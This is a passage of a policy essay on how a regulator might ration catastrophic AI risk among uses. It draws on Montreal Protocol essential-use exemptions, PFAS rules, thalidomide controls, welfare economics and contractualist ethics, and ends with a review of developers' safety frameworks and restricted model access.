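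Even then, a country may produce or import the chemical only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks can't supply what they need. Each country nominates its own uses. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of experts, recommends how much to allow and for how long, and the member countries decide. The panel also has to report which uses no longer qualify.

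Rationing by need doesn't require anyone to estimate how many skin cancers a tonne of CFCs causes or how many lives an inhaler saves. But need determines only who is eligible, and the members still have to agree on how many tonnes to allow.

### Inhalers, from exemption to expiry

Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. A European Commission strategy, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998), put world use at about 10,000 tonnes a year for some 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. Developed countries banned CFCs in 1996, when hundreds of millions of patients had no CFC-free replacement, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016). The members had already exempted inhalers for 1996 and 1997, along with the Space Shuttle, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/9*, and they later added torpedo maintenance in *Decision XII/9*.

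The category "inhalers" was too broad from the start. The *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* dates the first CFC-free inhaler for salbutamol, a common asthma drug, to 1994 in the United Kingdom, two years before the exemption took effect. The members narrowed the category in steps. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XII/2*, a CFC inhaler approved in a developed country after 2000 had to pass the essential-use test on its own. In 2003 TEAP concluded that selling substitutes would not displace CFC inhalers unless national regulators also acted. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members then required every nomination to specify the drug, the market and the quantity. They also decided to refuse CFCs to developed countries that submitted no plan for phasing out CFC salbutamol inhalers.

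The FDA, the US medicines regulator, proposed to withdraw the exemption one active ingredient at a time. One commenter asked it to let patients keep CFC "rescue" inhalers, but the agency replied that US law did not permit CFC use once acceptable alternatives existed.

American allocations then fell quickly. The members approved 1,900 tonnes for 2006, subject to a second review. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006) shows that the government allocated only 1,002 tonnes, and the EPA cut this to 167 tonnes for 2007. Manufacturers could draw on stockpiles, so patients switched more slowly than these figures suggest.

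Whether a substitute was feasible also depended on whether patients could afford it. Replacement inhalers from multinational companies could cost more than CFC inhalers made in developing countries, which was too much for poor patients. By 2010, MTOC judged that cheaper replacements had made CFC inhalers for salbutamol and one other drug non-essential in most importing countries. For 2015, the members authorised 183 tonnes of CFCs, all for China, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2*. The phase-out ended in 2016.

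The exemption lasted twenty years, but it protected patients and then ended. This worked partly because regulators could check whether a substitute delivered the same drug. It would be harder to check whether a weaker AI model could replace a stronger one in research nobody has done yet.

### Methyl bromide and claims of need

Farmers used methyl bromide, a toxic gas that destroys ozone, to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005, with exemptions for "critical" uses. Under the test quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualifies if losing it would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers have no feasible alternative. Society can function without strawberries, but losing a pesticide could disrupt the market for them, so by changing the definition, the members let in uses that the test for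 inhalers would have excluded.

American growers applied to the EPA, and the government turned their applications into a national nomination. A committee under TEAP reviewed it, the treaty's members approved an amount, and the EPA then issued a rule to allow production. This took up to three years. Applications for 2015 were due in August 2012, so growers had to forecast their need more than two years ahead.

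TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) explains how the committee handled these claims. It recommended less than a country requested when it thought feasible alternatives existed, or when the country hadn't shown that there were none. It used standard assumptions about doses and sometimes allowed extra time for growers to switch. Developed countries requested and received these amounts in selected years:

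| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86 percent |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 86 percent |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 86 percent |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84 percent |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84 percent |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 86 percent |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 100 percent |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100 percent |

The cuts seem to have been too small in the early years. The European Community requested 5,754 tonnes for 2005, received 4,393 and used 2,530. Japan received all 748 tonnes it requested and used 547. Growers may lose a crop if they request too little and lose nothing by requesting too much, so even honest ones will tend to request more than they expect to use. AI developers would have the same reason to overstate how much risk they need.

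The American figures are harder to interpret. The United States received an exemption for 9,553 tonnes for 2005 and reported using 7,170, but the reported use appears to cover only newly acquired gas. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the exemption, and their stocks fell by about 3,000 tonnes over the next year. If growers used most of those 3,000 tonnes, their original request was close to what they needed, but the claim that existing stocks couldn't supply them looks doubtful. TEAP points out that the stocks were private property and that their owners may not have made them available for critical uses.

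Europe requested nothing after 2008, but the United States still requested 235 tonnes for 2016. Differences in climate, pests and pesticide rules may explain some of this gap, but the American definition of need was also generous. CustomsMobile's *Appendix L to Subpart A of Part 82*, a copy of the American regulation, lists Californian strawberry growers whose fields had serious root disease or who reasonably expected it could develop without the gas. The campaign group Beyond Pesticides calls the whole exemption a loophole.

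Other rules can create a need. The last exemption in a developed country was for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the provincial government prohibited the main chemical alternatives to protect groundwater. Canada requested the same 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that Canada then reduced its requests and promised not to apply for 2026.

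Despite the padding, the amount granted fell by 97 percent between 2005 and 2015. This may overstate how far growers had adopted alternatives, because they may have used old stocks to make up some of the difference. Still, comparison with another methyl bromide exemption suggests that having to apply repeatedly made a difference. Countries may use the gas to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment without applying. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half of what the members granted for critical uses in 2005. According to TEAP, several alternatives are safer and at least as effective for treatment before shipment, and many countries still confuse the two categories. An AI regulator that permanently exempted "medical research" could have similar problems.

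### Persistent chemicals

Regulators have begun to apply the idea of essential use to PFAS, thousands of fluorinated chemicals that make products resist water, grease and heat but break down extremely slowly. In 2019 the chemist Ian Cousins and colleagues proposed dividing PFAS uses into those that are non-essential, such as ski wax, those that have adequate substitutes, and those that are essential for now, such as some workers' protective clothing.

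In April 2024 the European Commission published criteria for deciding which uses of the most harmful chemicals are essential. They use the same two-part test as the Montreal Protocol, but the Commission applies it to what the chemical does in a product rather than to the whole product. A stain-resistant coating on an ambulance's seats may therefore fail the test even though the ambulance is essential. A safer alternative is acceptable if it performs well enough for society, even if the original performs better. The criteria are guidance and bind companies only where legislators write them into particular laws.

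For AI, the Commission's approach would mean judging whether a use needs the dangerous ability. A hospital may need an AI system to schedule operations, but it doesn't need one that can design pathogens.

The European Union is also considering a broad restriction on PFAS with temporary exemptions. In March 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency issued a draft opinion that, according to TEAP, recommended a 12-year exemption for one PFAS in hand-held aircraft fire extinguishers. The draft proposed no exemption for a blend containing the same chemical, which might be used to protect cargo compartments. Those compartments now rely on recycled halon 1301, an ozone-destroying gas that TEAP expects to run out around 2035, give or take four years. If European rules block the blend, airlines will have a stronger claim that new halon is essential. Whether a dangerous product has a feasible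 substitute can therefore depend on another regulator's decision.

### Thalidomide

Drug regulators also permit some dangerous products for specific conditions. Thalidomide, which doctors gave pregnant women for nausea and insomnia, caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies before companies began withdrawing it in 1961. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

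American doctors and pharmacies must join a special programme before they can supply the drug. Patients who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and nobody receives more than four weeks' supply at a time.

The list of approved conditions did little to limit thalidomide's use. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and before 2006 they prescribed thalidomide mostly for cancer. The protection came mainly from controls on patients and pharmacies. AI companies that offer a model only to vetted users rely on similar controls, but a pregnancy test is far more reliable than any check on a user's intentions.

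### Four AI uses sorted both ways

Suppose a regulator has to judge four AI uses. The figures below are invented. Benefits are in millions of dollars a year and count only the gain over the safest substitute. As before, each unit of risk is one expected death a year and costs society $10 million.

| Use | Necessary? | Feasible substitute? | Verdict by need | Benefit | Risk | Benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
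| Film effects by studios | No | No | Refuse | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Outbreak forecasting by health agencies | Yes | Yes | Refuse | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Vaccine design by licensed laboratories | Yes | No | Allow | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| Emergency dispatch in remote towns | Yes | No | Allow | 40 | 8 | 5 |

A regulator who sorts uses by need allows vaccine design and emergency dispatch, which together produce $540 million in benefit and 18 units of risk. Sorting by benefit per unit of risk instead allows every use except emergency dispatch, which raises the total benefit to $1 billion and lowers the total risk to 13 units.

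Need and ratio give different answers on emergency dispatch because the test of need doesn't measure how much a use helps. The service saves four lives a year, but many small operators hold copies of the model that an attacker could steal, which adds eight expected deaths. Outbreak forecasting fails the test of need because an older model does the job adequately, although the better one would save 20 more lives and add two expected deaths. Film effects fail because nobody needs them, even though they offer the most benefit per unit of risk.

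Like other pass-or-fail tests, the test of need can't keep uses within a budget. Vaccine design and emergency dispatch would both still qualify even if only 13 units were available.

Sorting by need does require much less information. The regulator can answer both questions without estimating any probability, so errors in estimates of benefit and risk won't change the verdicts. Suppose each of those estimates has an independent error of one natural-log unit, as in the earlier examples. A ranking by ratio would then put emergency dispatch above vaccine design about one time in eight, although vaccine design's true ratio is ten times higher.

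The ranking could fail more dangerously if the regulator underestimated the risk of film effects. If thousands of studio employees had access to the model, the true risk might be 40 units instead of 1. The benefit per unit would then be $7.5 million, less than the harm per unit, and the regulator would have approved the worst use on the list because of one bad estimate. A regulator who sorted uses by need would have refused it.

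However, the studios would contest that refusal. Under the Montreal Protocol's wording, they could argue that films are critical to the cultural functioning of society, and with $300 million a year at stake, they could afford to argue it for a long time. The developer of the forecasting system would say that the older model isn't a feasible substitute. Under a test of need, one word in a definition can decide whether a whole industry is allowed any risk. A regulator who uses ratios would be lobbied too, but a small exaggeration would change the verdict only for a use near the cut-off.

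A regulator could combine the two methods by relying on ratios where they are clear and on need where they aren't. If the estimated ratios could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, a use with an estimate between $2.5 million and $40 million per unit could fall on either side of the $10 million cut-off. Emergency dispatch is the only use in that range. The regulator might allow the service for a year, on condition that the operators protect their copies of the model better, and then require them to reapply with evidence that no safer system would do.

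On the best estimate, that would still mean accepting eight deaths to save four. To defend it, the regulator would have to believe that people without an emergency service have a stronger claim than people who want better films. The philosopher Henry Shue makes a similar distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions of greenhouse gases.

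## What if some people gain and others bear the risk?

A regulator who ranks uses by benefit per unit of risk adds up everyone's benefits regardless of who receives them. Suppose the uses that fill a budget of 100 units save 1,000 lives a year, 950 of them in rich countries with 1 billion people and 50 in poor countries with 7 billion. If the million-death attack is equally likely to kill anyone, people in poor countries bear 87.5 of the 100 expected deaths. Poor countries can then expect to lose more lives than they gain, even though the world as a whole saves ten lives for each expected death.

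### Winners who could pay the losers

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few large projects meet this standard. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker tests. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

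Neither test requires anyone to pay. Suppose a railway is worth $10 million to its passengers and costs the people beside the track $4 million in noise. If the passengers pay the neighbours $5 million, everybody gains. If they pay nothing, the railway still passes Kaldor's test, and the neighbours are $4 million worse off. A ranking that measures benefits in money relies on the same reasoning.

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2000) points out that economists who insist on Pareto improvements would oppose taking money from rich people to give to a poor woman if the rich object. Yet standard risk analysis lets the same rich people expose her to danger against her will if their gain outweighs the risk to her.

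When the harm is death, the answer to Kaldor's question depends on whether people already know who will die. People may accept a modest payment for a small chance of dying, but someone who knows they will die may refuse any sum. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. No payment can do that for someone who has died, and money for their family compensates the family only for its own loss.

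Paying people in advance for bearing the risk looks cheap. One unit of risk of the million-death attack gives each person alive about a 1 in 8 billion chance of being killed. If a life is valued at $10 million, that chance is worth about an eighth of a cent, so a developer could compensate everyone in the world for a total of $10 million.

Endörfer gives an example of why paying people in advance for a risk isn't enough. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. His risk was one in a million and full compensation would be $500,000, so the expected value of his compensation was 50 cents. Endörfer thinks that even if Jeb had been paid this in advance, it would be callous to tell him he was owed nothing more. A developer that had paid everyone an eighth of a cent in advance would likewise still owe something to people injured in an attack. But if an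 attack had a million victims, the developer couldn't pay their claims, so a promise to compensate them afterwards would also be worth little.

### Whose dollars count for more?

Suppose two uses add the same risk. One gives $100 to a rich person, and the other gives $40 to someone with a tenth of the income. Counted in plain dollars, the first use is better. But $40 usually does more for a poor person than $100 does for a rich one. Economists can allow for this by multiplying each person's gain by

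(reference income ÷ person's income)^η,

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. If the reference is the rich person's income, the two uses compare as follows:

| η | Weight on the poorer person's dollars | Use that gives $100 to the rich person | Use that gives $40 to the poorer person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
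| 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 100 | 800 |

At η = 1 the weights are inversely proportional to income, and the second use wins by four to one. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising policies suggests 1.3, which doubles that ratio. A regulator doesn't need to know η exactly, because the second use wins at any value above 0.4.

Some economists would rather choose the larger total and redistribute the money afterwards. If the rich person received $100 and passed on $50, both people would be better off than under the second use. Even if the tax system lost half of what it collected, an $80 tax would give the other person $40 and leave the rich person $20 better off. This is a good argument if the transfer happens. Governments make few such transfers across borders, so a regulator that expects none should use the weights.

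Weights also change the dollar value placed on a death. On the earlier figures, someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American would have a value of statistical life of about $1.9 million. Suppose a use saves American hospitals $5 million per unit of risk, and each unit means one expected death among people at that level of consumption. Without weights, the use passes because the savings exceed $1.9 million. Weights inversely proportional to consumption multiply the value of the death by four, to $7.6 million, so the use fails.

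The regulator already values lives equally, so it should not also weight them by income. Emergency dispatch in remote towns saved four lives and caused eight expected deaths, so it isn't worthwhile even though the people it saves are poor.

Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions in objecting to plans that would cut greenhouse gases wherever cutting cost least. Such a plan might make a poor farmer give up a rice field, which releases methane, before a rich person had to give up a second car. Shue thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries. These plans apply the equimarginal principle to emissions, so his objection also counts against ranking uses of AI by their ratio of benefit to risk.

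Income weights answer only part of this objection. At η = 1, the $40 that the poor person needs for food scores 400, but a luxury worth $100 to each of five rich people scores 500. Shue would protect the food first, however many rich people wanted the luxury. A regulator could do this by reserving some of the risk budget for basic needs before ranking the other uses. It would then face disputes over what counts as a need, as regulators did with growers over methyl bromide.

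### Fair systems of risk

Utilitarians judge a policy by the total well-being it produces. They would reject measuring benefits in dollars, but if the regulator measures them in well-being, utilitarians have a strong case for the ratio rule, because any other division of the same risk produces less total well-being. They can also argue that the rule is fair over time, because if a regulator makes hundreds of decisions and different people win each time, most people gain from always choosing the largest total. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who didn't know which member of society they would be should choose the policy with the highest average well-being.

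Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts the argument from many decisions when it is applied to common accidents. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. But a nuclear war or another catastrophe on that scale would be too large for any number of good decisions to offset. Gains and losses also don't even out if the same people lose every year, as people in poor countries do in the opening example.

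Hansson also gives a case in which minimizing expected deaths may not be the right aim. Gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The only qualified repairman could stop the leak, but would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one person. But sparing him adds about nine expected deaths, and many people would find that unacceptable unless the repairman had refused to go.

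Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, then looks for exceptions that respect the person exposed. Requiring that the person gain from each risk separately would be too strict. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive to work, so that rule would stop all traffic. But people can exchange risks. I may endanger you by driving if you may do the same to me. Similarly, you might live near a factory whose products you never buy, while somebody else lives near the one that makes the products you do buy.

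Hansson therefore permits a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class and leave those workers barely better off than they would be outside society.

In the opening example, the division of AI risk fails even the weaker condition, because poor countries save 50 lives but bear 87.5 expected deaths. If the regulator moved 5 units of risk from uses that save 9.5 lives per unit in rich countries to uses that save 7.5 per unit in poor ones, poor countries would break even, and the world total would fall only from 1,000 lives to 990.

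A regulator can build this into the original maximisation by requiring that each group's benefits at least equal its expected harm. With two groups, the condition for the best division becomes

The sum (1 + μ₁) × marginal benefit to group 1 + (1 + μ₂) × marginal benefit to group 2 is the same for every use that receives some risk.

The extra weight μ (mu) is zero for a group that gains overall and can be positive for a group that only breaks even. In the example, lives saved in poor countries would count about 1.27 times as much (9.5 ÷ 7.5). This weight follows from the requirement that no group lose, so the regulator doesn't have to choose it.

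Hansson's full condition is harder to apply because he doesn't define "equitable". After the transfer, a person in a rich country would still receive about 72 times as much benefit as a person in a poor one, which few people would call equitable. The "system" can also be defined very broadly. A developer could claim that everyone gains from modern technology as a whole, and so include electricity and antibiotics in its case for a risky model. The regulator could prevent this by requiring AI to benefit each group, without counting the benefits of anything else.

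### Objections from a single person

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is permissible only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so preventing headaches, however many, can never justify letting one person die. A utilitarian would accept the death if it prevented enough headaches.

Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk, so contractualists have to decide when a person's objection counts. Johann Frick would judge it before anyone knows the outcome, which is called the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of three vaccines:

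| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg permanently paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 children recover fully, and 1,000 children whom doctors have already identified die |

If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. Anyone choosing for a single child would prefer it to the first, so Frick thinks the government can justify it to every child. The government can't justify the third vaccine to the 1,000 children for whom it is certain to fail.

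The ratio rule treats the second and third vaccines the same, because each leads to 1,000 expected deaths. Frick thinks a small risk to everyone is much easier to justify than certain death for a few known people. The million-death attack resembles the second vaccine if nobody can predict whom it would kill and everyone expects to gain from the AI uses that make it possible.

Rüger thinks Frick gives too much weight to knowing who the victims are. In one example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either shoot the one in the weakest box or injure the other 25, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the weakest one, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills one of them and 9.52 if he injures 25. Frick's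 view then allows the killing. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what is right.

On Frick's view, an AI developer could weaken objections by not finding out who would be hurt. If it knew that an attack would probably hit a particular city, the people there would have a strong complaint. A regulator that adopted this view would have to require developers to investigate who is most exposed.

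The alternative, called the ex post view, is to judge objections from the position of whoever ends up worst off. That would rule out air travel if one person was bound to die so that others could have convenient holidays. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a dilemma in which ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante theory may recommend much the same policies as adding up costs and benefits.

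Endörfer defends the ex post view by arguing that compensation can answer many of these objections. In his version, a harm counts in full if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. If ten million people under the flight paths each face a one-in-a-million risk, someone like Jeb is almost certain to be hurt. But a budget of 100 units means a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, so in all likelihood nobody will die. Endörfer allows that contractualists might then discount the harm by its improbability. Under his test, a few near-certain injuries from aircraft debris could therefore count for more than an AI risk that amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. The test wasn't designed for rare catastrophes, and a regulator shouldn't rely on it to limit them.

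### A limit for each person

Dose limits are a simpler way to protect individuals. The public limit for radiation keeps each person's added chance of cancer to about 1 in 20,000 a year, no matter how much other people would gain from a higher dose.

Suppose an AI system that controls chemical plants would save 500 lives a year across a country but give each of the 1,000 people in one town a 1 percent chance of being killed in a disaster. The system would save 50 lives for each expected death, so it would rank high on benefit per unit of risk. Limiting each person's risk of being killed to 1 in 20,000 would forbid the system until the developer cut the town's risk by a factor of 200. This limit protects the townspeople without requiring anyone to decide how many lives saved elsewhere would make up for theirs.

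If that much protection is impossible, keeping the limit means not saving 500 lives a year in order to avoid 10 expected deaths. In Hansson's factory, the same limit would forbid both sending the repairman and releasing the gas. Radiation rules make exceptions for informed volunteers in emergencies, and an AI regulator would need exceptions too.

As in research ethics, a limit on each person's risk does little against a danger that threatens everyone equally, so the ceiling on total risk is still needed.

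### Which risks do people accept?

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from people's behaviour how much risk they accept for a given benefit. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing and hunting with those of services such as electric power, and measured the benefits by spending or contributions to income. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also found that accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. If that were right, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, although the benefit per unit of risk would be only a quarter as high.

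Starr assumed that society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk by trial and error. But people may tolerate a danger because they don't know about it or can't stop it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon directly about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which undermines the claim that society had accepted them. They wanted stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or outside their control. Starr's factor of a thousand may therefore reflect unfamiliarity and lack of control as well as involuntariness, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as a fixed ratio.

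The risk of AI catastrophe is involuntary, unfamiliar and outside most people's control, so all these findings point towards a strict limit. People who use a chatbot choose to put up with its mistakes, but they don't choose the risk that someone else will use it to start a pandemic.

Recent polls measure people's fears better than the risks they would accept. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that roughly two-thirds of American adults wanted superhuman AI delayed until someone had proved it safe, or never developed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a May and June poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

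That low ranking doesn't show that voters accept the risk. Some may expect extinction to come long after they die, or think that voting can't prevent it. To learn what people accept, a pollster would have to describe both sides of a trade, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people in exchange for 1,000 lives saved each year. The answers might also depend on who receives the benefits.

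### Who is exposed and who is responsible?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of 272 experts, also asked who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. These are the typical median ratings:

| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Affected members of the public | 4–5 | 2–3 |
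| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

The experts considered AI users to be as vulnerable as the public, and assigned governments, regulators and standards bodies as much responsibility as developers. They rated companies that supply computing power among the least vulnerable and assigned them comparatively little responsibility.

The study calls the result moral hazard, which arises when the people who decide how much risk to take don't bear all the consequences. A developer that holds back a dangerous ability loses business to its rivals, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Aviation and medicine have the same problem, since passengers depend on engineers and patients depend on drug companies. Those industries reduce it with binding standards, enforcement and liability, but the study finds that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

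These ratings are experts' judgments about 24 kinds of risk, many of them far less severe than a mass-casualty attack. They also leave out benefits, so they can't show which groups lose overall. A patient, for example, could be highly vulnerable to AI and still gain more from it than anyone else.

The way benefits are shared may affect the size of the risk as well as its fairness. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits at 18 percent over five years, and at 11 percent even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The earlier case for giving the whole budget to one developer, which avoids the risk of building several models, did not include this danger. A regulator should add it to that developer's risk before comparing the options.

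### People who lose from delay

Refusing or delaying a use also harms people. If vaccine design would save 500 lives a year, delaying it two years for a review would let 1,000 people die. They didn't agree to the delay, just as the public didn't agree to the risk of an attack.

The conflict is greatest over superintelligence. Bostrom observes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a successful superintelligence might save many of them. In his model, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

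Suppose a launch today carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would reduce that to 8 percent. A healthy young person has a 0.1 percent chance of dying during that year, and a seriously ill person has a 10 percent chance.

| | Chance of surviving a launch now | Chance of surviving a launch in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy young person | 90 percent | 91.9 percent |
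| Seriously ill person | 90 percent | 82.8 percent |

The young person should want to wait, but the ill person would gain nothing from waiting, even if a year of work removed all the danger.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population would die during the year. Waiting therefore gives the average person a 91.3 percent chance of surviving, so a regulator who counted everyone equally would wait. Bostrom argues that a regulator who gave extra weight to the worst off would launch earlier, because the sick have less time left and the poor have less to lose.

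Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. On one view, a full life lasts about seventy years, and living much longer adds little. The young are then worst off, because they could lose most of a full life that the old have already had, so the regulator should wait longer. He rejects this view because people might want many more years if AI restored their health. He also recognises that people care about more than their own survival. For example, an old woman with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait.

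Unlike the argument about the sick, the argument that poor people gain more from a successful launch holds only if the benefits reach them. If only rich people could afford the new medicine for the first thirty years, many poor people would bear the same 10 percent risk of death and die of old age anyway. A developer that cites the poor as a reason to hurry should have to show how they would get the treatment.

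For ordinary uses, a regulator can often help the sick without rushing the most dangerous systems, for instance by reviewing medical tools first and favouring narrow models that can do the same work. This won't help a dying patient whose only hope is superintelligence. Her interest in a hurried launch is real, but so is the interest of the healthy people it would put at greater risk.

### People not yet born

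Future people can't vote, bid for risk allowances or accept payment for bearing a risk, but they would suffer much of the harm from some catastrophes. If an engineered virus kept circulating for centuries, people born in 2150 would still be dying of it, perhaps long after the product that made it possible was gone. A regulator who counted deaths only in the first year would miss most of them.

Standard discounting gives future people little weight. At 3 percent a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today. It makes sense to discount money, because people can invest it and future people will probably be richer, but neither is a reason to think that their deaths matter less.

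Extinction is harder to judge because it would prevent future people from existing. Contractualists have trouble explaining who could object to that, since people who are never born aren't made worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit still thought the loss would be immense. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

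Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, and counting them usually favours more caution. Suppose 0.8 percent of the people now alive would die during a year's delay that reduces the risk of extinction by only half a percentage point. On these figures, people now alive should refuse the delay, while anyone who gives future generations much weight should accept it. Those who would die during the delay are mostly old or ill today, and a society that asks them to wait could at least allocate the next units of risk to medicine.

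## Do companies and governments direct AI risk to the best uses today?

No government has set a total limit on catastrophic risk from AI and divided it among uses. AI companies come closest by giving some customers access to dangerous abilities that they withhold from others. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did this mainly with hacking skills, which are as useful for repairing software as for attacking it.

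### How developers define acceptable risk

A developer that wanted to ration risk would first have to say how much it accepts. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looked for such statements in the safety frameworks of 12 developers, the public policies that explain how they manage catastrophic risk. It scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria based on the framework of Campos and colleagues. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

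Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Every company scored below 10 percent on defining a risk tolerance except Meta (22 percent), OpenAI (16 percent) and xAI (13 percent). Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

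These definitions specify the size of a harm but not an acceptable probability, so OpenAI's doesn't distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing thousands of people from a 1 in a million chance. The researchers also found that almost no company described asking outsiders how much risk to accept.

The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI took the criteria from its own earlier work and had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a policy the company replaced in February 2026, so the score doesn't reflect Anthropic's current promise to weigh benefits against risks.

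Most of these policies work in two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The developer checks whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue training or release the model. Both steps depend only on danger, so they can't steer risk towards the more beneficial of two uses that need equally dangerous models.

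### Restricting a model to defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged for the model but promised up to $100 million in free usage.

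The claimed benefit is a head start for defenders. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders who fix their software before then remove flaws that attackers could otherwise use those models to find.

Anthropic also announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the clearest published criterion for deciding who should have a dangerous AI ability.

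The criterion measures how much harm an attack would do, but not how far access to the model would reduce the expected harm. Suppose 100 million people depend on one company's software, and its excellent security team could use the model to cut the annual chance of a major attack from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Another 20 million people depend on a smaller company's hospital software, and the model would cut its annual chance from 5 percent to 3 percent. Access would spare an expected 100,000 people a year from an attack in the first case and 400,000 in the second. If giving access to either company added the same risk of theft or misuse, the smaller one should get it first.

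Restricting access makes it harder for criminals to use the model, but a partner's employee could still misuse it. The restriction also doesn't reduce risks that arise before deployment, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Until software companies repair the flaws the model finds, attackers may find them too.

### What the defenders achieved

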